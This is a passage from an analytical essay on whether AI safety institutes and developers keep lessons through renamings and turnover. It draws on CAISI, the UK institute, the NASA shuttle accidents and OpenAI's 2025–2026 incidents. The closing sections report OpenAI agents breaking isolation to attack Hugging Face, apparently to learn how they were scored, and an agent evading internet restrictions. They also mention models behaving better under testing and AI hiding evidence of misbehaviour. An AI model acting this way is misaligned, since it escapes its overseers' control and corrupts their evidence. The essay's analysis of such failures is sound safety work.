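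The change in mandate is more likely than the change of name to have caused safety lessons to be lost. CAISI's evaluations concentrate on what the government calls demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. An evaluator who had noticed a problem that is harder to demonstrate, such as a model behaving better when it seemed to know it was being tested, could still mention it, but the mandate gives nobody a clear duty to follow it up. It is not known whether any such concern was lost in 2025.

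### Directors who leave within days or months

CAISI had two directors in April 2026. The White House asked Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days after he took charge. MeriTalk cites a *Washington Post* report that officials acted after realizing he had worked for Anthropic. Some in the administration blamed its feud with Anthropic, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, Hindustan Times' reprint of a *Wall Street Journal* article. Burns appears to be the same researcher who left OpenAI's Superalignment effort in 2024.

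Chris Fall took over later that month. Johnson reports in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* that Fall had held several senior government science posts, including director of the Energy Department's Office of Science. Fall resigned in July. Arvind Raman, NIST's director only since 30 June, became acting head of CAISI as well.

A Commerce Department official played down the disruption, telling Axios that the department had always meant Fall's appointment to be temporary, that Raman was already reviewing candidates, and that the department expected to announce a new director within weeks. In early November, the AP reported that the centre still had no permanent head and that the head of NIST was its acting director. The centre's web page listed no director in late November, and no permanent appointment had been reported by the start of December 2026.

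Burns can't have taken much institutional memory with him after a few days, and Fall probably took little after three months. The more serious problem is that neither stayed long enough to acquire much. A new director needs time to learn which results the staff distrust, what a developer promised in a private meeting, and whom to call when a test goes wrong. Fall resigned by the time he could have learned these things, and his successor had to learn them while also running the rest of NIST.

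The permanent staff below a director and the managers above can make up for some of this, but NIST's managers were also changing. Of the seven leadership changes listed in its June 2025 slides, six were acting appointments, and Craig Burkhardt, the director who presented the slides, was also acting. An acting head can run an office well, but she may be reluctant to start a two-year project or quarrel with another agency when she may hold the job for only a few more weeks.

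The reported reason for removing Burns may do lasting harm. People who have worked inside a developer know things about its testing that no published report contains, such as how much time a team gets before a launch. If a director can lose the job for having worked at an unpopular company, candidates with that knowledge will be less willing to apply. The government must guard against conflicts of interest when it hires from companies it tests, but it can do so by keeping those hires out of decisions about their former employers.

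It has also become less clear whom the centre answers to. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, relaying an October 2026 report by The Information, said that Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre about six months earlier. They were Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to the two men. The AP's sources, two former officials, described an informal version of this in November, saying staff at the centre had been told to report to a White House office.

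Trump had also named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new group coordinating federal work on AI. A developer with an awkward test result might now reasonably report it to any of several offices. Unless those offices share what developers tell them, each will have an incomplete record.

### The instruction to stop publishing

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order on AI security that gave a large role to other agencies. According to a letter from Senator Ted Budd (2026) to Cairncross and Kratsios, the order directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models. The head of the NSA decides when it is appropriate to share these assessments with developers and researchers.

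About a week later, the *Journal* reported that Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government put the order into effect. The centre would keep evaluating models internally. Officials had also told it in May to remove an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. The accounts came from unnamed people familiar with the matter. In its reply to the *Journal*, the White House said the administration was working closely together but did not address the instruction.

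CAISI continued to publish some work, whatever officials ordered. On 17 July it released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) summarizes the findings of the full 21-page document. In the autumn, the centre also issued guidance on preparing for incidents during model training and evaluation, which NIST listed among its news by mid-November. The AP's statement in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research is therefore too broad.

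The instruction may have covered only some models, or the officials may have made exceptions. The assessments since the 2025 renaming that are highlighted in Budd's letter and on NIST's pages mostly examined Chinese models, first DeepSeek's and then GLM-5.2. By contrast, the old institute had published a joint pre-deployment test with the UK. So even before June 2026, CAISI may have told the public little about the weaknesses of American models, except where it used them for comparison.

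The GLM-5.2 assessment shows what a published record can preserve. It reports that the model's overall ability was close to that of an OpenAI model from December 2025, and that its safeguards allowed help with developing cyber exploits. It also explains that a difference of 400 points on its capability scale means ten times the odds of solving a task, and two appendices describe the evaluations and the comparison method. Someone who joins the centre in 2028 could use this to check whether a new score means the same thing as an old one, even if everyone who worked on the assessment has left.

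Publication keeps copies outside the centre, where its next reorganization can't remove them, and lets outsiders check for mistakes, though an internal report could give the same explanation in more detail. Budd, a Republican who supports the order's security aims, made a similar point when he asked the administration to allow as much publication as possible. He argued that open findings benefit future researchers, and that CAISI's public work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models.

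Outside copies can preserve some of what an institute deletes. CDO Magazine's account of the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI was still online after officials had told CAISI to delete its own announcement. Historians can learn from it that the agreements existed and covered testing both before and after release. But trade magazines rarely describe a test method in enough detail for anyone to repeat it.

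Classification makes the problem worse in some ways, because only people with clearance and a reason to look can retrieve classified results, and former staff can't freely discuss what they remember. The United States kept the production of Fogbank secret but still lost the knowledge of how to make it. A good classified archive may, however, outlast a neglected public web page. NIST currently says the centre's job is to lead unclassified evaluations. If another agency holds the classified results for the same model, people at the centre may know how a test worked without knowing the results in the most serious cases.

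Outsiders have also had trouble getting records by legal means. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act for documents on the administration's voluntary framework for testing AI, and reached an agreement with the government in September. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, Cairncross's office then declined to produce key documents. Some of these documents may contain details that would help an attacker, but withholding them keeps researchers from learning from the framework's early mistakes and leaves the offices that run it responsible for preserving that record.

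### Whether a new name alone loses anything

Most renamings come with other changes, so it is hard to tell how much harm the new name does by itself. The second renaming of the US institute comes closer to isolating that effect. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an executive order that made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

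The order defines "Super Intelligence" as the technologies that an existing federal law calls artificial intelligence, according to the text reproduced in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*. The centre's main task also stayed the same. The opening sentence of NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats, almost word for word, the 2025 description of the centre as an industry contact for testing and research, with "SI" in place of "AI".

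Work on incidents also continued. In May 2026, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) made the case for adding AI to the government's existing incident response plans. The centre then lost Fall, received the instruction about publishing and changed its name, and by mid-November it had issued its guidance on incident readiness. The two documents may not come from a single project.

One likely reason is that more than one part of NIST held the knowledge. Cihon worked at CAISI, while Raunak worked at NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which kept its name. When a small institute is part of a larger, older organization, staff elsewhere in that organization remember its work, which is probably the best argument for having kept CAISI at NIST in 2025.

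A new name makes old records harder to find. The day after the order, staff changed the title of NIST's general web page about AI, first published in 2017, to *Super intelligence*. The page still links to documents under their original names, such as the AI Risk Management Framework, so someone who starts there will find them. But someone who searches for "Super Intelligence" guidance may miss nearly everything NIST wrote before October 2026. A researcher looking for the centre's work now has to know three names for the centre.

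The new term is also ambiguous. AI researchers had long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than people. An official who finds a federal document on "SI incidents" in 2030 could easily think it concerns such a system rather than ordinary AI models. Staff who lived through the change won't make this mistake, so it will become more common as they leave.

These are retrieval problems, and an archivist could fix most of them with redirects and a page listing the old names. The order makes that slightly awkward because it also directs the executive branch not to acknowledge the terms "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in any applicable setting. If officials applied this to old documents, they would remove the link between the new term and the earlier records. They had not done so by November, when NIST's news list still included items about artificial intelligence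 and the GLM-5.2 assessment kept its original title.

Renaming also takes time. Dinner (2026), in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, used internal NASA documents and meeting recordings to describe how the agency was changing its communications and digital systems to comply, with senior officials pushing to go faster. NASA is much larger than the AI centre and has far more pages to change. But a tiny team that spends a week changing names could have used that week to write down how its tests work.

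A name change can also lead to changes in an institute's responsibilities. The order calls for Trump's science adviser to propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence" and to say whether it should expand or replace the current definition of AI. If Congress adopted a different definition, the centre's responsibilities might change.

### The UK's AI Security Institute

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. The institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The government set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

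As in the US, the new name came with a narrower mandate. Questions about bias and other social harms were the most likely to be left with no one responsible for them, while researchers who tested models for hacking or biological risks could continue much as before. The institute stayed in the same government department and kept its chair, Ian Hogarth, through the renaming. Inspect, the testing software it had released to the public in 2024, remained available. The abbreviation, AISI, also stayed the same, which spared researchers some of the trouble caused by the three American names.

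The two institutes kept working together under their new names. They had done joint testing as safety institutes, and NIST's November list includes a joint item by the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI. A partner abroad can help preserve lessons because a new administration in Washington doesn't control British files or dismiss British staff. However, the partner can preserve only what the two institutes shared.

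The American centre also has much less money than its British counterpart. The AP puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. That would pay for 40 people if the centre spent it all on staff at $250,000 each. The British institute could afford several people who understand the same test, while a much smaller one may have to rely on a single expert.

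The public evidence roughly suggests that Britain only renamed its institute while the United States damaged its own, but this isn't a controlled comparison. The British government had been in office for seven months when it renamed the institute and was not trying to repudiate it, whereas the American renaming followed a change of president and party. Political conflict may have caused both the restructuring and the departures in the US, in which case a different structure would not have prevented the departures.

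### The case for restructuring

Governments set up these institutes in 2023, mostly to study chatbots, and the same arrangements probably don't suit agents that can break into computers. The NSA knows much more about cyberattacks than a civilian standards agency. In his letter, Budd calls the NSA's expertise world-class and suggests that the agency work with CAISI. A classified process can also test a model against real government weaknesses, which should stay secret.

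The administration also has practical reasons for moving the centre's leaders closer to the president. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the move was needed. If a test finds that a model can attack power stations, the result should reach people who can act on it that day. The AP also reports that some people expect the move to give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A reorganized centre with good funding might retain more of what it has learned than a poorly funded one left as it was.

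Close ties with industry help in a similar way. Testers who talk regularly to developers hear about failures that never appear in a report, and companies are more willing to share a model before release with an office they know. But industry did not support all of the changes in 2026, and the *Journal* reported that OpenAI and other companies had urged officials to preserve CAISI's power. Some administration officials complained that the June order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

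Such duplication could help preserve institutional memory if both groups kept good records and shared them. It is harmful if the new group starts from nothing and has to rediscover which tests give misleading results. The government could avoid this by assigning CAISI's evaluators to the new group for its first few months. None of the security arguments requires the centre to go without a permanent head or to stop publishing test methods that contain no secrets.

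Critics of the proposed move told the AP that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. A softened report could harm institutional memory more than a missing one, because later staff may trust it instead of running the test again, as they would know to do if they found no report.

Moving three senior officials out of a centre of about 40 people could remove those who know most about its agreements, its disputed results and who is good at what. They could still answer questions after moving to the White House, at least for a while. But senior White House staff usually leave when a president does, and Trump's term ends in January 2029. NIST's career staff normally stay through a change of president, so they have a chance to explain old decisions to newcomers.

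## Whether a repeated failure shows that a lesson was forgotten

When an organization has two similar accidents, people often conclude that it forgot the lessons of the first. The board that investigated the loss of NASA's space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 asked how the agency could have forgotten the lessons of *Challenger* so quickly. The same question arises about OpenAI because one of its agents got past restrictions on its internet access in September 2026, ten weeks after other agents had broken into Hugging Face.

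A repeated failure is weak evidence on its own that an organization forgot a lesson. As in the invented case of the two escapes, an organization that never learned the lesson, or knew it and ignored it, can look the same from outside as one that forgot it. The organization may also have been still fixing the original problem, or have faced a new one that only resembled it.

### What would show that an organization forgot

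To show that a lesson was forgotten, an investigator needs proof that the organization once used it. A report that recommends a rule isn't enough, because organizations accept many recommendations they never carry out. The best proof is a decision that changed because of the lesson, such as managers delaying a launch because a system failed a new test.

She also has to show that people later stopped applying the lesson and no longer knew it. If the minutes of a launch meeting show an engineer explaining the rule and a manager going ahead anyway, the lesson had not been forgotten. Forgetting is more likely if nobody raised the rule and several people at the meeting later said they had never heard of it.

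To blame turnover or a reorganization for the loss of a lesson, an investigator needs evidence linking the two. The loss has to come after the change, and there should be a plausible way that the change caused it. For example, the only person who maintained a test might have left in March, and the test might have stopped working in April. A comparison with a similar team that kept its staff would be stronger evidence, but accident investigators almost never have one.

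| Explanation | What the records should contain |
|---|---|
| People forgot the lesson | Old decisions that followed the rule, later ones that didn't, and staff who had never heard of it |
| Nobody learned it | An inquiry that blamed something else, or a recommendation that nobody carried out |
| The fix was unfinished | Open tasks and deadlines that kept slipping |
| Managers overrode it | A warning, followed by a decision to go ahead |
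| The problem was new | A safeguard that still worked against the old danger |

These explanations can all be true of one accident, since there are usually several lessons to learn from an accident and an organization may keep some and lose others, as NASA did.

### What NASA changed after *Challenger*

*Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked past a rubber O-ring that sealed a joint in one of the booster rockets. *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, after foam from its fuel tank struck it during the launch. NASA had known about both faults for years but continued to fly the shuttles.

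The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) contains the fullest comparison of the two accidents. One Board member, the former astronaut Sally Ride, had also served on the Rogers Commission, which investigated *Challenger*. She saw "echoes" of that accident in the loss of *Columbia*.

NASA seems to have learned and retained the technical lesson. It spent 32 months redesigning and requalifying the booster before flying the shuttle again. The shuttle then completed 87 missions before *Columbia* was lost, and the booster joint did not cause that accident.

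NASA also adopted one of the main organizational lessons. The Commission had found that the people running parts of the shuttle programme felt more accountable to their own space centres than to the programme. In response, NASA moved the programme's management from the Johnson Space Center in Houston to its headquarters in Washington, where it stayed for about ten years. This change in how NASA ran the shuttle is the kind of evidence an investigator needs.

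NASA did much less to act on the lesson about independent safety staff. The Commission wanted a headquarters safety office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office in July 1986 but, as the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found, never gave it that authority. Safety staff at the space centres still got most of their money from the programmes they were supposed to check. Congress's auditors criticized this in 1990, and NASA still hadn't changed it by 2003. These problems don't show that NASA forgot the reform, because it never made it.

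The Commission had also criticized NASA for analysing trends badly. Seventeen years later, the Board found that the agency still had no systematic way to identify them. The Board was also surprised by how long NASA took to compile the data it requested. "It didn't get fixed last time," Board member Steven Wallace said, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Investigators find ‘echoes’ of previous shuttle disaster*.

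### What had lapsed by the time of *Columbia*

In February 1996, NASA moved management of the shuttle programme back to Johnson Space Center. Bryan O'Connor, who ran the programme at headquarters, objected that this would restore the flawed structure from before the *Challenger* accident. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, NASA's head, Daniel Goldin, gave him several chances to make his case but then went ahead with the move, and O'Connor resigned.

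Nobody had forgotten the lesson at that point. O'Connor knew the rule and the reason for it, and he explained both to the person making the decision. But overriding a lesson can lead to forgetting it later, because the people who remember it best may leave in protest. O'Connor returned to NASA in 2002 as head of safety. That year NASA also moved the programme's management back to headquarters, so this reform was in force again, at least formally, when *Columbia* launched.

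NASA dropped other safeguards from the 1980s because managers thought they were excessive, which is disagreeing with a lesson rather than forgetting it. By early 1991, less than three years after the shuttle had returned to flight, the agency was planning to cut the programme's costs by 3–5% a year. Some people believed that it had overreacted to the Commission and added too many layers of safety inspection. They may have been partly right, as an outside review in 1994 found that the first cuts had come mainly from efficiencies and had not significantly affected what the programme could do.

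The best evidence that NASA forgot the lesson is how it dealt with the foam. Before *Challenger*, engineers saw damaged O-rings on several flights, and each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, and it happened again with foam. The shuttle's design did not allow for foam strikes, but after enough safe landings NASA treated them as a routine maintenance issue.

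In October 2002, a large piece of foam hit one of the space shuttle's boosters. Managers classified the event lower than earlier foam losses from the same part of the tank and postponed the deadline for a fix until after *Columbia*'s flight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found no trail of documents showing growing concern about foam, like the one booster engineers left before *Challenger*. If people had remembered the lesson of the O-rings and been overruled, some of them would probably have put their objections in writing.

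This silence may instead mean that NASA had only ever learned that cold O-rings are dangerous, and not the broader lesson that surviving a fault doesn't make it safe. In that case, its staff couldn't have forgotten the broader lesson. To tell which explanation is right, an investigator would need an example from the late 1980s of NASA stopping flights because of a fault that had so far done no harm. NASA did ground the shuttle over cracked parts and faulty wiring, but those faults could obviously lead to the loss of the vehicle.

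After *Challenger*, NASA tried to give serious problems more attention by labelling some faults "in-family", meaning that they fell within its engineers' experience. Foam strikes got this label, so they received less attention than before.

The role of safety staff in meetings also changed without much benefit. Nobody thought to include them in the telephone conference on the night before *Challenger*'s launch. During *Columbia*'s flight they attended the important meetings, but only listened and agreed. They might have done so because they had forgotten why they were supposed to be there, or because their budget depended on the programme. The Board put more weight on their lack of independence and authority than on forgetting.

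### Staff cuts, contracting out and the schedule

NASA lost a great many people between the two accidents. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board gives these figures for the shuttle programme:

| Shuttle workforce | 1993 | 2002 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All NASA staff | 3,781 | 1,718 | −55% |
| NASA headquarters staff only | 120 | 12 | −90% |
| Contractors' staff | 26,310 | 15,744 | −40% |
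| Total | 30,091 | 17,462 | −42% |

NASA probably lost knowledge because of the way it cut staff. It relied on early retirement, buyouts, and ordinary departures, and it froze hiring for most of the 1990s. Early retirement removes people with long experience, and a hiring freeze means nobody arrives in time to learn from them. In 2000, an independent team reported that some technical areas were only "one-deep", meaning NASA depended on a single person in each.

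In 1996, NASA also gave one contractor, United Space Alliance, responsibility for most of the shuttle's operations. Experienced engineers changed jobs, and less experienced ones took over management posts. NASA stopped doing tens of thousands of its own inspections. The Board concluded that the changes had eroded NASA's own engineering skills and made its safety system weaker and more complicated.

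This loss of expertise mattered during *Columbia*'s flight. Boeing engineers used a computer model called Crater to estimate the damage the foam had done to the shuttle. The impact was 400 times outside the range in which anyone had validated the model. NASA's engineers and managers didn't know Crater well and lacked the training to judge the result, so they relied on Boeing's engineers. Contracting out could plausibly have led to the bad decision in this way. To show that it did, an investigator would have to establish that people at NASA had understood Crater's limits before the cuts and were among those who left.

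The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found no evidence that combining contracts under one firm had by itself added technical risk. But it thought the transfer of responsibilities had made the programme more complicated and created barriers to communication. These problems were hard to see at the time, and NASA's safety advisory panel had approved combining the contracts in November 1996.

It is also hard to separate the effects of lost memory from those of a staff shortage. NASA cut staff without replacing most of them, so it is unclear from its record which loss did more harm. If it had replaced every engineer who left with an equally skilled newcomer, it would have had enough staff to investigate the foam, despite losing just as much institutional memory. Keeping only its longest-serving engineers would have preserved the memory of *Challenger*, but there still might not have been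 anyone free to look at the problem.

Schedule pressure had a more direct effect. The White House had effectively put NASA on probation over the cost of the International Space Station, and the agency was determined to launch Node 2, an important section of the station, by 19 February 2004. The Board found that managers dismissed suggestions that this date would be hard to meet. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing *Columbia*'s flight, was also due to manage launch integration for the next shuttle mission and wanted to avoid delaying it.

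Better memory of *Challenger* might not have changed much in *Columbia*'s case. The Rogers Commission had given a chapter to the same kind of pressure, so the danger was well known. After both accidents, investigators found that managers had asked worried engineers to prove that a flight was unsafe, when they should have asked for proof that it was safe. Before *Columbia* was lost, managers also turned down requests for images that might have proved the danger.

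Some of what went wrong at NASA may have come from old habits that persisted rather than lessons that were forgotten. The Board described organizational culture as a force that survives reorganizations and changes of key staff. NASA's managers had inherited a confident, can-do attitude from the Moon landings and kept it through two decades of departures, although it was a poor fit for an underfunded shuttle programme. If turnover were the main cause of the second accident, we would expect it to have weakened these old habits along with the newer lessons.

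The evidence on *Columbia* points more to unfinished reforms and decisions to override known lessons than to forgetting. Forgetting probably still contributed to how NASA treated the foam, and the staff cuts may well have contributed to the forgetting.

### Drug companies after a serious error

NASA is only one organization, and it had only two fatal shuttle accidents. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, looked for the same pattern in a larger group. They used the shuttle accidents to develop a theory that organizations swing between focusing on safety and on other goals, and that a serious error starts the swing back to safety. They then tested the theory on all the drug companies that introduced a new drug with US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval from 1997 to 2004.

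Of the 146 companies, 48 had a serious error in this period, according to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes*. A serious error could be the withdrawal of a drug for safety reasons, the FDA's refusal to approve a new one, or a new boxed warning on a drug's label. The researchers measured a company's focus on safety by its drug testing and its scientific articles connected to new clinical trials, and its focus on innovation by its patent applications.

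After a serious error, companies applied for significantly fewer patents, tested more and published more articles about trials. This extra caution declined over time, and other activities grew again and led to later errors. Polidoro said that no data point in the sample showed a company concentrating equally on both goals.

The study is good evidence that attention to safety fades, but much weaker evidence that turnover is the cause. UT Austin News lists turnover, reorganization, new executives, complacency and pressure from investors among the possible causes of forgetting. None of the measures it describes records how many people left or which teams a company reorganized, so the other causes could explain the fading just as well as turnover.

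The decline in tests and articles may have a cause other than forgetting. When a drug causes unexpected harm, the company has a specific question to answer, and the regulator may require new trials. Once the company has its answer, testing should fall. A company that had fully learned its lesson would show the same decline as one that had lost interest. Counts of trials and patents also don't measure whether the staff still knew what had gone wrong.

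Drugs also take years to develop, so a company may receive a boxed warning today because of a decision it made long before its previous error. That would look like a relapse even if the company had made no bad decisions since that error. Still, the study compares many companies over eight years, which provides far more evidence than any single accident. Because its theory came from NASA, the shuttle accidents can't count as separate confirmation of it.

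Liu and Triantis, in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors*, turned the idea into a computer simulation. It has no new data, but it makes the assumptions easier to see. An organization has a stock of knowledge, K, and pays a certain amount of attention to safety, S. When S is higher than K, knowledge grows towards it. When S is lower, knowledge shrinks at this rate:

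loss of knowledge = (K − S) / T

T sets how long knowledge takes to fade. If knowledge (K) starts at 100, attention has dropped to 40, and T is two years, knowledge falls to about 62 after two years and keeps moving towards 40. The equation has no term for staff, so an organization in this model can forget even if nobody leaves.

The model is a useful reminder that organizations can forget without turnover, but it assumes that knowledge disappears when people stop paying attention, so it isn't evidence that this happens. A developer whose managers have lost interest in containment may still employ the engineers who know how to do it, and it could recover by listening to them. If those engineers have left, renewed interest from managers would help much less.

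### What OpenAI learned from a sycophantic model

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

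OpenAI trains its models partly with reward signals, which are scores that make the model more likely to give the kinds of answers that score highly. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor answers that agree with the user. OpenAI's early assessment was that this change and several others had each looked beneficial but had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

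The April failure wasn't a case of forgetting, because OpenAI had never built this lesson into its launch process. Its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy. But no pre-launch test measured it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

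In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised changes to training and to the model's instructions, along with more safeguards for honesty. In a fuller account a few days later, it added changes to how it approves launches. It would test for sycophancy before release and formally consider behaviour problems, such as deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It would consider blocking a launch on testers' judgement even when the numbers looked good.

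There is good evidence that OpenAI used at least part of the lesson within about three months. Its *GPT-5 System Card*, published in August 2025, includes a sycophancy evaluation in which GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052 and a recent version of GPT-4o scored 0.145 (lower is better). OpenAI had also used sycophancy ratings in training the new model.

Then, in September 2025, TechCrunch's *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT's personality* reported that the company was merging its Model Behavior team into the larger Post Training team. Model Behavior had about 14 researchers, who worked on the models' personality and on reducing sycophancy. Its founding head, Joanne Jang, moved to a new research project inside OpenAI. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that it was time to bring the work closer to core model development.

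The merger did not immediately erase the lesson, and OpenAI did more to apply at least one related lesson in the two months that followed. In November 2025, its system card addendum for GPT-5.1 included tests of mental health and emotional reliance among the standard safety tests. Before April, the company had been researching emotional reliance but had not included it in the launch process.

System cards can answer only part of the question. A published score proves that somebody ran a test, but not that a bad score would have stopped the launch. OpenAI says it describes its safety testing in system cards for big new launches. The April update was one of a series of changes to an existing model, and such releases may not get a card. If a later card left out the sycophancy score, the company might have dropped the test or run it without publishing the result.

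The merger probably put the promise to trust testers' judgement at the most risk. Any team can run a test, but someone needs the experience to notice that a model feels wrong and the standing to delay a launch for that reason. Moving these people closer to training could let them object to a bad reward signal sooner but make them less independent, as with safety specialists who join product groups. To show that OpenAI had forgotten this promise, an investigator would need to find a later launch where testers raised doubts and nobody remembered that such doubts could block it.

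A second sycophantic model would not be enough to show that OpenAI had forgotten the lesson of the first. The later model might flatter people for a new reason, such as what it had stored about them over months of conversation. Even if OpenAI had run its old test every time, it might have missed the problem because the test did not cover such long conversations.

### Two containment failures in ten weeks

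OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, during an evaluation of their hacking abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to find out how the evaluation was scored.

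OpenAI later discussed the breakout publicly at the Black Hat security conference, which The Next Web counts in the company's favour. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a restriction on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused most other work in which its most capable models use tools, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press connected the wider pause to separate incidents in which agents probed US government websites over the summer.

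The July attack is hard to describe as forgetting. OpenAI already intended to keep the agents isolated, so the basic rule was in force when the safeguards failed. The cooperation among hundreds of agents may have been a new problem that existing tests did not cover. Isolating dangerous software is an old lesson in computer security, but if OpenAI should have done it properly, then it failed to learn from others rather than forgetting something it once knew.

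In September, OpenAI did have a lesson it could have forgotten, but ten weeks is a very short time to forget one. Researchers found a yearly loss of 13% for car suppliers' deliberate improvements. If that were the chance of losing any one lesson in a year, the chance of losing it in ten weeks would be less than 3%. Even at the ambulance companies' much faster rate, it would be about 24%. By contrast, the *Challenger* and *Columbia* disasters were 17 years apart, and at the car suppliers' rate NASA would have kept only about 9% of its lessons from 1986.

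These rates are crude, but OpenAI was also still visibly dealing with the attack when the second failure occurred. METR had published its findings less than four weeks earlier, and the company had only recently restarted its largest training run. It is hard to believe that the staff responsible for containment no longer knew what had happened in July.

An unfinished fix seems the most likely explanation. The July agents were in an evaluation while the September agent was in a training run, and OpenAI may have repaired its evaluation environments but not yet its training environments. It said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, so it evidently considered the existing ones inadequate. Its records of repair tasks would show whether the fix was still unfinished. If engineers had marked the relevant repair as complete and a later change had undone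 it, forgetting would become more plausible.

Managers might also have known that the repair was incomplete and restarted training anyway. OpenAI had commercial reasons to hurry. The Next Web reported in August that the company was preparing for a stock market listing, and that Sam Altman had told staff to cut back on side projects and concentrate on ChatGPT. This doesn't show that anybody gave in to the pressure, and the company's pauses in August and September show that it would accept some delay, at least after an incident. To prove that managers knowingly went ahead, an investigator would need evidence of a warning from before 20 September and of a decision to continue despite it.

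Whether the September incident repeated the July one depends on how broadly the lesson of July is stated. If the lesson was that agents must not be able to reach the open internet, September was clearly a repeat. If it was that large groups of agents may organize an attack together, September was different, because it involved a single agent consulting a chatbot. It is fairer to use the wording the company chose after the first incident, since critics can state a lesson broadly enough to make almost any failure look like a repeat, and a company can state it narrowly enough to make almost any failure look new.

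Staff departures explain little about either failure. Johannes Heidecke left in July, the same month as the disputed changes to the Preparedness team. That timing could fit the second incident, but experienced staff took over the work. OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, its main technical contact for the outside investigators, only after both failures.

His dismissal could matter more for a later incident. At OpenAI's overall turnover of about 18% a year, fewer than 4% of its staff would have left between the two incidents, but about a third would have left by July 2028. If a boundary then failed for the same reason as in 2026, forgetting would be a much more plausible explanation, and investigators should check whether anyone who had worked on the first incident was still there to recognize the problem.

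## What helps lessons survive departures and reorganizations

OpenAI can't keep everyone who worked there during the Hugging Face attack, and it will probably reorganize again, but it can decide now where to store what they know. Organizations have tried many ways of preserving such knowledge, and the evidence for them ranges from a large hospital study to little more than common sense.

### Turning failures into tests

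After a model fails, engineers can write an automated check for that failure, called a regression test, and run it on every later model. This builds the lesson into the company's tools, so it doesn't depend on employees remembering it. OpenAI's sycophancy evaluation, which it ran on GPT-5, is an example.

Car suppliers provide some of the best evidence for this practice, since they lost knowledge more slowly when they had embedded it in technology. *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* also reports that gains from changes to the production process faded, while gains from quality assurance, which presumably includes inspections, did not.

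But unlike a supplier, which inspects much the same part every year, an AI developer runs old tests on new models. The test questions may leak into the training data, or every model may pass so easily that the result means nothing. A newer model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave better than usual. OpenAI has recommended that developers track this behavior and set thresholds for blocking a model, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

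In the invented case of the escaped model, the automated test became outdated because it covered only the routes its author had thought of. Since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI has had teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the live internet, escape security boundaries and contact agents they are meant to be isolated from. This method may stay useful for longer, because a stronger model may try routes that nobody listed. The model might also find a gap and not report it, so the developer needs independent logs of what it did. In October 2026, METR urged developers to treat the tools that record AI behaviour as critical to security, because AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

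Old tests also accumulate. Suppose a developer adds 30 tests a year, and each one wrongly fails 1% of the time. After one year, a launch has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99³⁰). After five years and 150 tests, the chance is 78%. Staff would soon learn to ignore failed tests or delete whichever one was blocking a launch.

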